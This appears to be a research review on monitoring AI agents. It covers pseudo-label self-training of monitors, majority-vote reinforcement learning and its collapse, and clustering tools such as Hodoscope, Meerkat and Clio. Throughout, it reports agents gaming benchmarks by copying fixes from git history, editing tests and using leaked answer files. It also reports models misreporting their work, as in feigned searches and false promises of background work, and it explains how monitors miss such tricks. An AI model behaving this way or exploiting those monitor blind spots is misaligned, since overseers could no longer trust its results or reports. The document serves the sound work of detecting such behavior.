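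The innocent explanation is not very reassuring for pseudo-labels, because a monitor that can't solve a problem will have trouble recognizing a wrong solution. A close relative of the monitored model probably can't solve many of the problems that model can't, so its labels would be least reliable where the monitored model makes mistakes. This matters less for misbehavior that is easy to recognize, such as deleting a file the user asked to keep.

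Related judges vary in how lenient they are. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer, but they also rejected 35% of the correct answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a medical benchmark, while Llama models showed no strong bias. The bias was lower on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions, so specific questions may produce fairer labels than a request for an overall judgment.

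### What leniency does to the pseudo-labels

Khullar and colleagues found that a monitor's favorable bias raised scores more for broken patches than for working ones, and no threshold can correct that. If the bias were the same on every output, the ranking would not change, and the developer could correct the bias by adjusting the threshold. But even a constant bias towards one model family does damage when the traffic comes from several models. Pseudo-labels would mark that family's outputs as "fine" too often, and a monitor trained on them could learn to treat the family's style as a sign of good behavior.

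Suppose leniency makes the labeler catch only 30 of the batch's 50 bad outputs, down from 40. The pseudo-labels are now wrong on 40% of the bad outputs, more than the third that Wei and colleagues' theorem allows. The 20 missed outputs are also unlikely to be a random sample. If they share a type of excuse that both models accept, training will teach the monitor to accept it more consistently. The problem gets worse if the verdicts are also used to train the monitored model.

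A labeler from another family avoids this bias, but it may still be inaccurate. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten current models reviewed programs written by themselves and by other models. Half of the programs were wrong because the author had relied on a false assumption. Seven reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. These results hold only for the information that the reviewers received, and plain misbehavior may be easier to recognize than a false assumption. On this task, though, every reviewer misjudged more than a third of either the correct programs or the wrong ones, and the theorem does not guarantee that training on any reviewer's verdicts would correct the mistakes.

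## Majority-vote training: when the model supplies its own reward

The self-training described so far improves a monitor and leaves the monitored model alone. Test-time reinforcement learning instead trains a model on a reward that comes from its own answers. Zuo and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for questions without an answer key, mainly in mathematics. It works like this:

1. The model writes many answers to a question, typically 16 to 64.
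2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next questions, and its votes supply the new pseudo-labels.

Suppose 7 of 16 answers are "12", 4 are "15", and the other 5 are all different. The average reward is about 0.44, so each "12" scores 0.56 above average and everything else 0.44 below. If the right answer is 15, training on this question pushes the model away from it. With a gold label, each "15" would have scored 0.75 above average.

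Researchers have tested the method almost entirely on questions with one right answer, and answering these is very different from judging an agent's conduct. But the questions have gold labels that the training never uses, so researchers can measure how often the votes are wrong and how the wrong votes affect the model.

### Gains and collapses

Majority-vote training can produce large gains. Wilson, Huang and Huang recount in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, a single answer was right more often than the majority of 64 answers had been before. In six comparisons from two other papers, majority-vote training produced 55% to 100% of the improvement from training with gold answers.

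Some of this improvement probably comes from better formatting. When Wilson and colleagues trained a model with gold labels, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. They also note that Qwen models, which most of these experiments use, improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

The gains often don't last. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority-vote rewards on Qwen and Llama models and found that only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining kept improving. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, collapsed after about 500 steps, and ended up giving 0 as its final answer to every question. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. Since all the sampled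 answers were 0, they all matched the majority and earned full reward.

The reward can't undo this kind of collapse, because updates depend on differences between the rewards for answers to the same question. When every answer agrees, all the rewards are the same.

### The case that wrong votes feed on themselves

The obvious explanation is confirmation bias, in which a wrong answer that wins one vote wins the next more easily, as in the example with "12" and "15". Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call this "false-popular mode collapse" in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and find that wrong majorities become much more frequent as problems get harder.

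Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested the explanation by training the same models with gold labels, with majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels after removing every question whose vote was wrong. Performance with all the majority-vote labels rose at first and then fell sharply, and the labels' accuracy was already declining before performance fell. Training stayed stable when the wrong votes were removed. The pattern was similar for three sizes of Qwen3 and for Phi-4-mini, on math and on logic puzzles.

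Removing the wrong votes prevents the collapse, which is good evidence that they cause it. It doesn't establish which property of the wrong votes is responsible, because removing them also removes the hardest questions. It also requires gold labels, which majority-vote training is supposed to do without.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, March 2026) argues more generally that every reward computed from a model's own outputs, whether from votes or confidence, ends up "sharpening" the model. Training concentrates probability on the answers the model already preferred. This helps if the model tends to be confident when it is right, and does harm if it doesn't.

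Sharpening can work quickly. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, and each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by 1.5. After five updates, the model gives the wrong answer 86% of the time and the right one about 9% of the time. If the starting rates were swapped, the same five updates would raise accuracy from 45% to 86%.

In experiments by He and colleagues, performance rose and then fell with every reward of this kind. The timing of the collapse depended on the starting model rather than on engineering choices. On this view, a developer can delay the collapse by choosing a better model but can't prevent it through tuning.

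### How wrong votes can cancel

Sharpening can't fully explain the effect of majority-vote training, because strengthening the answers a model already prefers on each question would never make a wrong majority answer right. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards and tested it on 134 hard problems it had not trained on. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%). Comparing two halves of the same set of samples produced such a change only 7% of the time. Of the 68 answers that were initially right, only 3 became wrong. The improvement must have come from training on other questions.

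Their explanation is that a model learns from batches of questions, so the vote on any one question has very little influence. Each training step in these runs used 256 questions, split into two updates of 128. In a batch of 64 to 128, a question's own answers account for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers that question. The first batch had 76 questions on which the majority was wrong but at least one answer was right. By their estimate, the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other questions had more influence than the wrong label.

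To make this precise, write the update from a batch of $B$ questions as

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j} (r_{ij} - \bar r_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i).$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the reward for answer $y_{ij}$ to question $x_i$, and $\bar r_i$ is the average reward for that question. The last factor is the direction to change the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that answer more likely. So $g_i$ is the contribution of question $x_i$ to the update, and $G$ is the sum of the contributions from all questions.

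Now compare the update from majority votes with the one that gold labels would have produced from the same answers:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the model moves only 80% as far in the right direction, which is like training a little more slowly. $E_\perp$ is the part of the update perpendicular to the right direction. Its length relative to that of $G_{\text{gold}}$ is the *misdirection*, $R_\perp$.

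Misdirection depends on whether the errors add up. A hundred steps in random directions take a walker about ten steps from the start, while a hundred in the same direction take the walker a hundred. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions have wrong labels. Then

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

The error from one question has typical size $s_e$, and the gold push has typical size $s_g$. The alignment $\rho_g$ measures how much the gold pushes from different questions point the same way. The corresponding alignment for the errors, $\rho_e$, measures error coherence, the degree to which wrong labels on different examples push training in the same direction.

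Take equal sizes, 30% wrong labels, and a gold alignment of 0.02. The misdirection is then as follows.

| Questions in the batch | Errors unaligned ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors aligned ($\rho_e = 0.045$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.45 |

A larger batch removes nearly all the misdirection when errors are unaligned, even though 30% of the labels are still wrong. When errors are aligned, the misdirection never drops below 0.45, which turns the update about 24 degrees away from the right direction. Both alignment values are realistic, but they come from different models. In the smaller model, some kinds of error had an alignment of about 0.045, but the gold alignment was only 0.008, which would raise the minimum misdirection to about 0.7.

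### What the measurements found

The errors from majority votes were almost completely unaligned. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the gold alignment was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on questions with a wrong one. The alignment of the errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a purely random reward.

Wilson and colleagues then compared whole updates on five models. Even gold labels give somewhat different updates on different questions, so they needed a baseline. They split the questions in half and measured the cosine between the gold updates from the two halves. The cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then replaced one of the gold updates with a majority-vote update.

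| Model | Gold and gold | Majority vote and gold | Corrected for noise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

The last column estimates what the cosine would be with an unlimited number of questions. It divides the majority-gold match by $\sqrt{YZ}$, where $Y$ is how well gold updates match each other and $Z$ is the same measure for majority-vote updates. This estimate can exceed 1, although a true cosine can't. On all five models, majority-vote updates pointed in the same direction as gold updates, within the margin of error.

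The most informative experiment kept the number of errors fixed and changed their pattern. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the researchers flipped the gold rewards of some answers between right and wrong. They chose these answers either at random or by a rule that picked the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the noise-corrected cosine between each resulting update and the true gold update.

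| Share of rewards flipped | Random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Arithmetic explains the middle column. If 30% of rewards flip at random, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and an incorrect one gets 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the model learns more slowly, but correct answers still do better. When the flips follow a rule, the model learns that rule. With 30% of rewards flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from correct answers, which means the shared errors more than canceled the push toward correct answers that gold labels would give, and also pushed the model in other wrong directions.

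The main measurements of how closely votes match gold labels leave out questions on which every answer earned the same gold reward, though a real training run includes them. These made up 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. When all the answers to a question are wrong but not identical, gold labels provide no training signal, but majority voting still rewards one of the wrong answers. With the omitted questions included, the noise-corrected cosine was still 0.99, but the misdirection in an actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

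### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts agree that if a model that never changes usually gets a question wrong, voting will return the wrong answer. They disagree about whether training on many questions can do better than that. Early in training, the evidence favors Wilson and colleagues, and even He and colleagues report that wrong majority votes can improve reasoning.

Longer training can produce different results. The runs that Wilson and colleagues analyzed lasted 26 steps, while the Qwen model that answered 0 took about 500 to collapse. Even in the short runs, training with gold labels worked better. After 20 steps, the majority answer on MATH-500 was right 77.2% of the time with majority-vote training and 84.5% with gold labels, up from 74.7% at the start. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap in a test on the hardest problems, so ordinary noise in the votes probably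 isn't the cause.

Wilson and colleagues also checked whether errors build up from step to step. The errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03 with each other, compared with 0.40 for gold updates and 0.001 for a random reward. Over $T$ steps, the total error grew roughly as $T^{0.59}$, slightly faster than a random walk, and the total gold push grew roughly as $T^{0.76}$. If those rates continued, the gold push would stay ahead indefinitely and the model would never collapse, so a collapse requires the errors to become more aligned or the gold push to weaken.

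Both are plausible. As training makes a model's answers more alike, a bad habit can spread from one question to the next. In the extreme case, the model answers 0 to everything and makes the same error on every question. Meanwhile, the model becomes unanimous on more questions, and those stop contributing any signal. If this is right, wrong votes are mostly harmless while the errors are specific to each question, and become destructive once the model makes the same kind of error across questions. Wilson and colleagues did not measure error alignment throughout a run that collapses, which would test this directly.

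Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to some questions with the model's most common wrong answers, then left those labels fixed. Qwen models kept most of their gains on math and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, although Llama models got worse at 50%. Majority votes make the same kind of mistakes, but here the wrong labels couldn't change along with the model, and the remaining labels were correct. So the feedback loop seems to do more damage than the wrong answers.

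In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues corrected a limited number of wrong votes and compared ways of choosing which to correct. Training still collapsed when they chose votes at random or by how uncertain the model was, but mostly didn't collapse when they chose the votes whose correction would change the rewards most. These votes are typically on questions where a sizable minority of answers is right, because a wrong vote penalizes every right answer. The number of wrong votes alone therefore doesn't determine whether training collapses. But the experiment measured the size of the error on each question, so it can't show whether errors on different questions pushed the model in the same direction.

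Wilson et al. warn that the same errors can accumulate when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, so they recommend a varied supply of new ones. He et al., however, found that training on a small set of questions avoids collapse, even when the model initially prefers the wrong answer to all of them. This may be because the model's answers to a small set soon become unanimous, so the updates stop before the damage spreads to other questions.

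### Safeguards and their measured effects

The most effective safeguard so far is to get gold labels for some of the questions. Wang and colleagues built CARE, which uses two small classifiers to sort questions during training. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other estimates how much a correction would change the rewards. For the two larger models in the table, CARE trained on the majority vote for the 25% of questions that looked most reliable, obtained gold labels for another 20%, and discarded the remaining 55%. The table shows average scores, in percent, on six sets of math problems.

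| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Majority vote, with gold labels for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with gold labels for a chosen 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Gold labels only | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Gold labels for a random fifth of the questions barely helped when majority votes supplied the rest. The models did better when the researchers dropped the majority votes and trained on those gold labels alone. On these datasets, then, most of the benefit of a safeguard comes from not training on doubtful votes.

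Another approach checks the answers with a tool. In Liao and colleagues' system, a language model turns the reasoning behind each answer into a short program and runs it. An answer gets extra votes if it matches the program's output. Average scores on three sets of math problems were 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than with plain majority voting, depending on the model. The largest relative gain, from 15.8% to 20.8%, was on a competition with only 30 problems, so it amounts to one or two more correct answers. The tool adds evidence from outside the model's own distribution of answers, but the program can repeat a mistake if the model misread the problem.

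*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside evidence. Its method takes the usual vote, briefly trains a copy of the model to avoid its most common responses, and then takes a second vote. It picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, an average that is low if either share is low. An answer with 60% of the first vote and 10% of the second scores 0.17 and loses to one with 30% of both, which scores 0.30. Average scores on eight benchmarks rose by 1.0 and 0.7 points for two Qwen3 models and by 3.6 points for a Llama model that had barely gained from ordinary voting. The method assumes that right answers survive the brief training better than wrong ones, but a deep misconception might survive it just as well.

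Preparing the model beforehand can also help. Rahman and colleagues further pretrained a Llama model on mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. The resulting model improved under majority-vote rewards, while the standard instruction-tuned Llama did not. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't work, so the reasoning seems to be the important part.

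A developer could also break the feedback loop by taking all the votes from the original model. When Wilson and colleagues tried this at step 20, the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's (33% of majorities were correct, against 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold push, compared with 98% for the current model's votes.

### When the reward is a verdict on conduct

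None of these experiments tested rewards from a monitor that reads what an agent did and labels it "fine" or "bad". There are reasons to expect the monitor's errors to cancel less well than errors in mathematics do.

Wrong answers to different math problems have little in common, so learning to answer 12 to one problem doesn't make a wrong answer of 340 to another more likely. But wrong verdicts on conduct often have the same cause. If a monitor accepts "I was cleaning up temporary files" as an excuse for deleting things, it will accept it in task after task, and each time the reward pushes the agent towards the same excuse. These repeated errors resemble the flips by length more than the random ones. Taking a vote among more judges may not help much, since the errors of Kohli's nine judges were strongly correlated.

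The closest measurement is of a learned reward model that Wilson and colleagues applied to math answers. Its errors had an alignment of 0.054, against 0.0003 for majority votes on the same answers. Yet its update had a noise-corrected cosine of 0.98 with the gold update, so the two pointed in nearly the same direction. A reward for length alone had a lower alignment, 0.014, but a cosine of −0.42. Alignment alone therefore doesn't predict the harm, which also depends on how large the errors are and whether they oppose the gold update. The 0.98 is encouraging, but it describes the model before any training on that reward, and the model can learn to exploit the scores once training begins. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates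 or declines.

The problem is worse when misbehavior is rare. A batch of 256 tasks with 16 attempts each contains 4,096 attempts. If 0.01% of them are bad, most batches contain none, but a monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless attempts would still penalize about 41 per batch. Random false alarms would mostly cancel out over many batches. But if they all involved commands that look dangerous, for example, the agent would learn to avoid such commands, and the penalties for real misbehavior would have little effect.

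Majority voting would also be a poor way to train the monitor. If a monitor always answers "fine", its answers always match the majority and it earns full reward, just like the model that always answered 0. Anyone who read that model's answers could see it had collapsed, but the monitor's collapse would be harder to notice because its answers would look like those of a working monitor watching a well-behaved agent.

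Some of the safeguards carry over in part. A developer can still discard doubtful verdicts and use gold labels on the attempts where a correction would change the rewards most. However, CARE's classifiers need examples of wrong votes, and missed misbehavior would supply very few. Tools can check some facts about the agent's conduct, for example by comparing its report with a log of changed files or rerunning the tests it says it passed, but they can't determine whether the user would have allowed the change.

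## Hodoscope: clustering agent actions for human review

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) lets a person decide which of an AI agent's actions count as misbehavior, whereas most of the methods covered so far leave that decision to an algorithm. It uses unlabeled data only to choose which actions the person should read.

Zhong and colleagues wanted to catch tricks that existing monitors don't recognize. Some agents working on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, ran `git log`, which lists a project's changes, and found the official fix there. When shown one of these actions, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers described the trick. Self-training on verdicts like the first would teach a monitor to ignore the trick.

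### Mapping what agents do

Hodoscope needs at least two groups of agent runs, such as different models on the same benchmark or one model on different versions of a task. It works like this:

1. The software splits each run into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason.
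3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. An algorithm called t-SNE places all the actions on a flat map and tries to keep similar ones together.
5. For each group, the software compares how densely its actions cover each part of the map with the average for the other groups.
6. A person reads actions from the areas where one group stands out.

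Without the summaries, actions tend to cluster by codebase. A command that reads 20 lines of a file in Django, a web framework, shares many more rare names with other actions in Django than with the same command in SymPy, an algebra library. The codebase is thus a salient latent factor unrelated to conduct. The researchers remove it by prompting the summarizer to leave out file paths and the names of libraries and functions, so both commands become "Read a range of lines from a source file". They refined this prompt on 19 ordinary actions, none of which involved cheating.

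To compare groups, let $\hat f_g(p)$ be the density of group $g$'s actions at point $p$ on the map. With $K$ groups, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

Suppose one of 15 models has 17% of its actions in a small area, four models have 5% there, and the other ten have none. The average for the other 14 models is 1.4%, so the first model exceeds it by 15.6 percentage points. Subtracting the average cancels out any property that is equally common in every group, however salient. This is an advantage over HaloScope, where an evenly split topic could hide the false answers.

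Reviewers can click around the map or follow a suggested order. The order starts with the action that has the largest density difference in its group. Each remaining action $i$, at position $x_i$, then gets the score

$$\text{score}(i) = w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,$$

where $w$ turns the density difference into a weight between 0 and 1, and $S$ is the set of actions already chosen. An action with a weight of 0.9 at a distance of 0.2 from the nearest chosen action scores 0.18. It loses to one with a weight of 0.3 at a distance of 1.5, which scores 0.45. The distance term keeps the reviewer from reading the same trick twenty times.

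### Three cases

The new discovery came from Commit0, a benchmark that strips most of the code from a real software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. The project's history was still available, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and found that commands that accessed this history formed a cluster that stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, making up 17.3% of its actions. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. OpenHands, which had published the scores, notes that the model had finished its tasks unusually quickly before the fix.

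Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks and these models lost two each. Any one of them could have lost two tasks by chance. The evidence is much stronger for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost five.

In the other two cases, the researchers rediscovered known problems. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions revealed several kinds of cheating, including editing the tests and writing code that treated a test as a special case. The third case was the `git log` trick on SWE-bench, used by the model iQuest-Coder-V1. The cluster contained 79 of the model's 4,006 actions, or 2.0%, but was easy to see on the map. Each investigation required reading at most 12 actions, which took less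 than ten minutes.

### How much reading the map saves

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would go through, in the suggested order, before reaching the first clear case of misbehavior. They repeated this with parts of the system removed one at a time. The results are averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the data.

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench (iQuest) |
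|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full system required 6 to 23 times less reading than a random order, but comparing groups, Hodoscope's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the densest areas of a model's own actions was enough, probably because repeated history commands get nearly identical summaries and form a tight cluster. The summaries mattered most for iQuest, where the system did no better than random without them. Models from 2024 worked about as well as the default ones for the summaries and embeddings. Even with the default models, processing the 11,855 actions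 in the iQuest comparison cost about $35.

These figures measure when a bad action appears, but a reviewer might not recognize it. On average, 5.6 of the first 20 actions were clear misbehavior on Commit0, but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 for iQuest. A reviewer who saw a single `git log` among 19 other commands could easily dismiss it, as Claude did. The figures also cover only the group where the misbehavior occurred. A reviewer who didn't know which of 15 models was cheating would have to start on each model's list.

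The misbehavior was also far more common than in deployment traffic, making up between 1.1% and 17.3% of the actions in the groups under study. A reviewer reading actions in random order finds the first bad one after about 1/prevalence actions, which matches the last row of the table. At a prevalence of 0.01%, that would be 10,000 actions, and a 23-fold reduction would still leave more than 400 to read. The reduction would probably be smaller, since a few isolated actions may not form a cluster.

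### From a cluster to a monitor

Hodoscope avoids the orientation problem because a person reads each cluster and decides whether it is bad. But the reviewer has to understand the task to do this. For example, running `git log` is normal when fixing a bug, but it was cheating here because the history contained the answer. A reviewer has to make this judgment again for each new cluster.

Once a person has identified a behavior, an automated monitor can look for it across all runs. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench by adding six actions from the map to a judge's prompt, with comments explaining why those actions were cheating. The basic prompt already told the judge to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests. The last two columns show the share of cheating runs that each judge caught when it raised a false alarm on 5% of honest runs.

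| Judge | AUROC, basic prompt | AUROC with examples | Caught, basic prompt | Caught with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples raised the weakest judge's AUROC by 6.5 points, but it still caught nothing at this false-alarm rate. The same examples made the best judge considerably worse. The researchers suggest that they may have made it focus on particular tricks instead of using its own broader judgment. If so, developers should describe a newly found behavior to a strong judge only when the judge doesn't already recognize it. Claude didn't recognize the `git log` trick at first, and a description of it reversed Claude's verdict, although the researchers tried this on only one run.

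All these tests used prompts. A developer could also train a probe on a named cluster, since training sets usually lack examples of misbehavior. The iQuest cluster would provide 79. Some of these labels might be wrong, because an agent can run `git log` without looking for the answer.

People can also find behaviors to name by reading transcripts. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), staff at the research organization Transluce read individual coding sessions and picked out two habits: overstating success, and weakening the review of the agent's own work without permission. They turned each description into detailed instructions for a language-model judge. The judge found severe cases of each habit in about 2% of sessions in a public dataset of real coding sessions, but almost none in Transluce's own traffic. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026)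 also has users specify a vocabulary of behaviors before a model labels the transcript. Starting from a vocabulary makes the labels easier to reproduce, but the vocabulary won't include behaviors nobody has thought of.

### Is misbehavior distinctive?

Hodoscope's comparison works only if misbehavior is more common in some groups than in others. If all 15 models in the earlier example had 17% of their actions in the same area, the density difference there would be zero. A developer who compares a new model with its predecessor could therefore miss any misbehavior that both share. Comparing different tasks can reveal some of this misbehavior, as it did for GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench, but not misbehavior that appears in every task.

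The map highlights harmless differences between models, such as a preference for a different way of debugging, just as brightly as harmful ones. Zhong and colleagues accept this as a consequence of leaving the judgment to people. But they don't report how many highlighted clusters turned out to be harmless, which a developer would need to know to estimate how much effort reviewing them would take.

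Some misbehavior may look the same as normal behavior. In a conference abstract, Datadog, a software-monitoring company, describes trying to detect misbehavior in 656 runs of Claude models from the number, order and variety of the agent's tool calls. On well-defined tasks, every run it flagged did contain misbehavior. On vague tasks, 30% of the misaligned runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs. Hodoscope might do better because its summaries contain more information than counts of tool calls, but it is also hardest to tell what the user wanted when the task is vague.

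The summaries can hide misbehavior. Because they leave out file names, reading a source file in Django looks like reading one in SymPy, but deleting a temporary file could also look like deleting a file the user wanted to keep. The summarizer's input is one action and its result, without the user's instructions, which is often too little to determine whether the action was authorized.

Flattening 3,072 dimensions to two also distorts distances. If t-SNE stretches an area of the map to twice its size, every group's density there is halved, and so is the difference between groups, which makes the area less prominent. The stretching doesn't change which group is denser, so reviewers can still use the map to find the right group. Placing unrelated actions on top of one another would be worse, because a harmless group could then mask a harmful one. The full system's results varied little between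 runs, each of which used a new map, so distortion probably wasn't a serious problem on these benchmarks. However, the researchers chose t-SNE partly because its clusters were the easiest to interpret, and that doesn't guarantee the clusters are accurate.

Hodoscope can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions that are each acceptable, because it maps actions one at a time. Such harm does occur in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI then added monitoring of whole trajectories to answer the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

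*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, addresses this with Meerkat, a system that clusters whole runs or conversations. An AI agent then searches the clusters for a violation that someone has described in words. In one test, six conversations that together helped with a biological attack were hidden among about 600. A judge that read each conversation separately had an average precision near zero (1 would mean ranking all six first). Meerkat reached 0.142, which is still low. It did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, where it found that the top-ranked entry had secretly given its agent files with correct answers. Replacing the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model lowered the top entry's score from 81.8% to 71.7% and its rank from first to 14th. Unlike Hodoscope, Meerkat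 needs a description of what to look for and relies on a language model to recognize it.

### Clustering real traffic

Hodoscope's three cases all came from benchmarks, whereas Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the best-known system for clustering deployment traffic, was applied to conversations with Claude. A model summarizes each conversation, an algorithm groups the summaries by their embeddings, and a model names each group. Clio's two-dimensional map is only for display, so its distortions don't affect the clusters. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy.

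Clio found misuse that was not visible in single conversations. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but staff investigated and concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. The company doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone, so people still make the final decision, as they do with Hodoscope.

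Clio also exposed systematic errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where these ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Self-training would reinforce errors that are concentrated in one kind of conversation, so finding them before training is valuable. But the comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct and can't reveal anything that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

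These examples concern misuse by people. A later study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is closer to monitoring the model's own conduct. It clustered 998,481 tool calls by Claude-based agents and had Claude rate each call's risk from 1 to 10. The riskiest clusters included hiding code that steals access keys, though Anthropic believes many of these were tests rather than real attacks. The study averaged the ratings within each cluster and dropped clusters that were too small, and both steps hide rare events. If one call in a cluster of 1,000 is rated 10 and the rest are rated 1, the average is 1.009. Tamkin and colleagues likewise warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

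OpenAI has used users' reactions to choose which conversations to examine. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and diagnose whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, it kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. Clustering the diagnoses reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which suggests that comparing groups can work on real traffic as well as on benchmarks. However, doubling the prevalence helps only a little when misbehavior is rare, and a user who never notices a deception may show no change in mood.

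In a related OpenAI project, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched for new misbehavior before a model's release. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and ran an automated audit on the results. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because the behavior was fairly common. They add that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

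Simulated replies could also give Hodoscope better groups to compare. Ordinary traffic from two models differs partly because their users ask for different things, but in a simulation both models would respond to the same conversations. Any remaining difference would come from the models or from flaws in the simulation, which can be large. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

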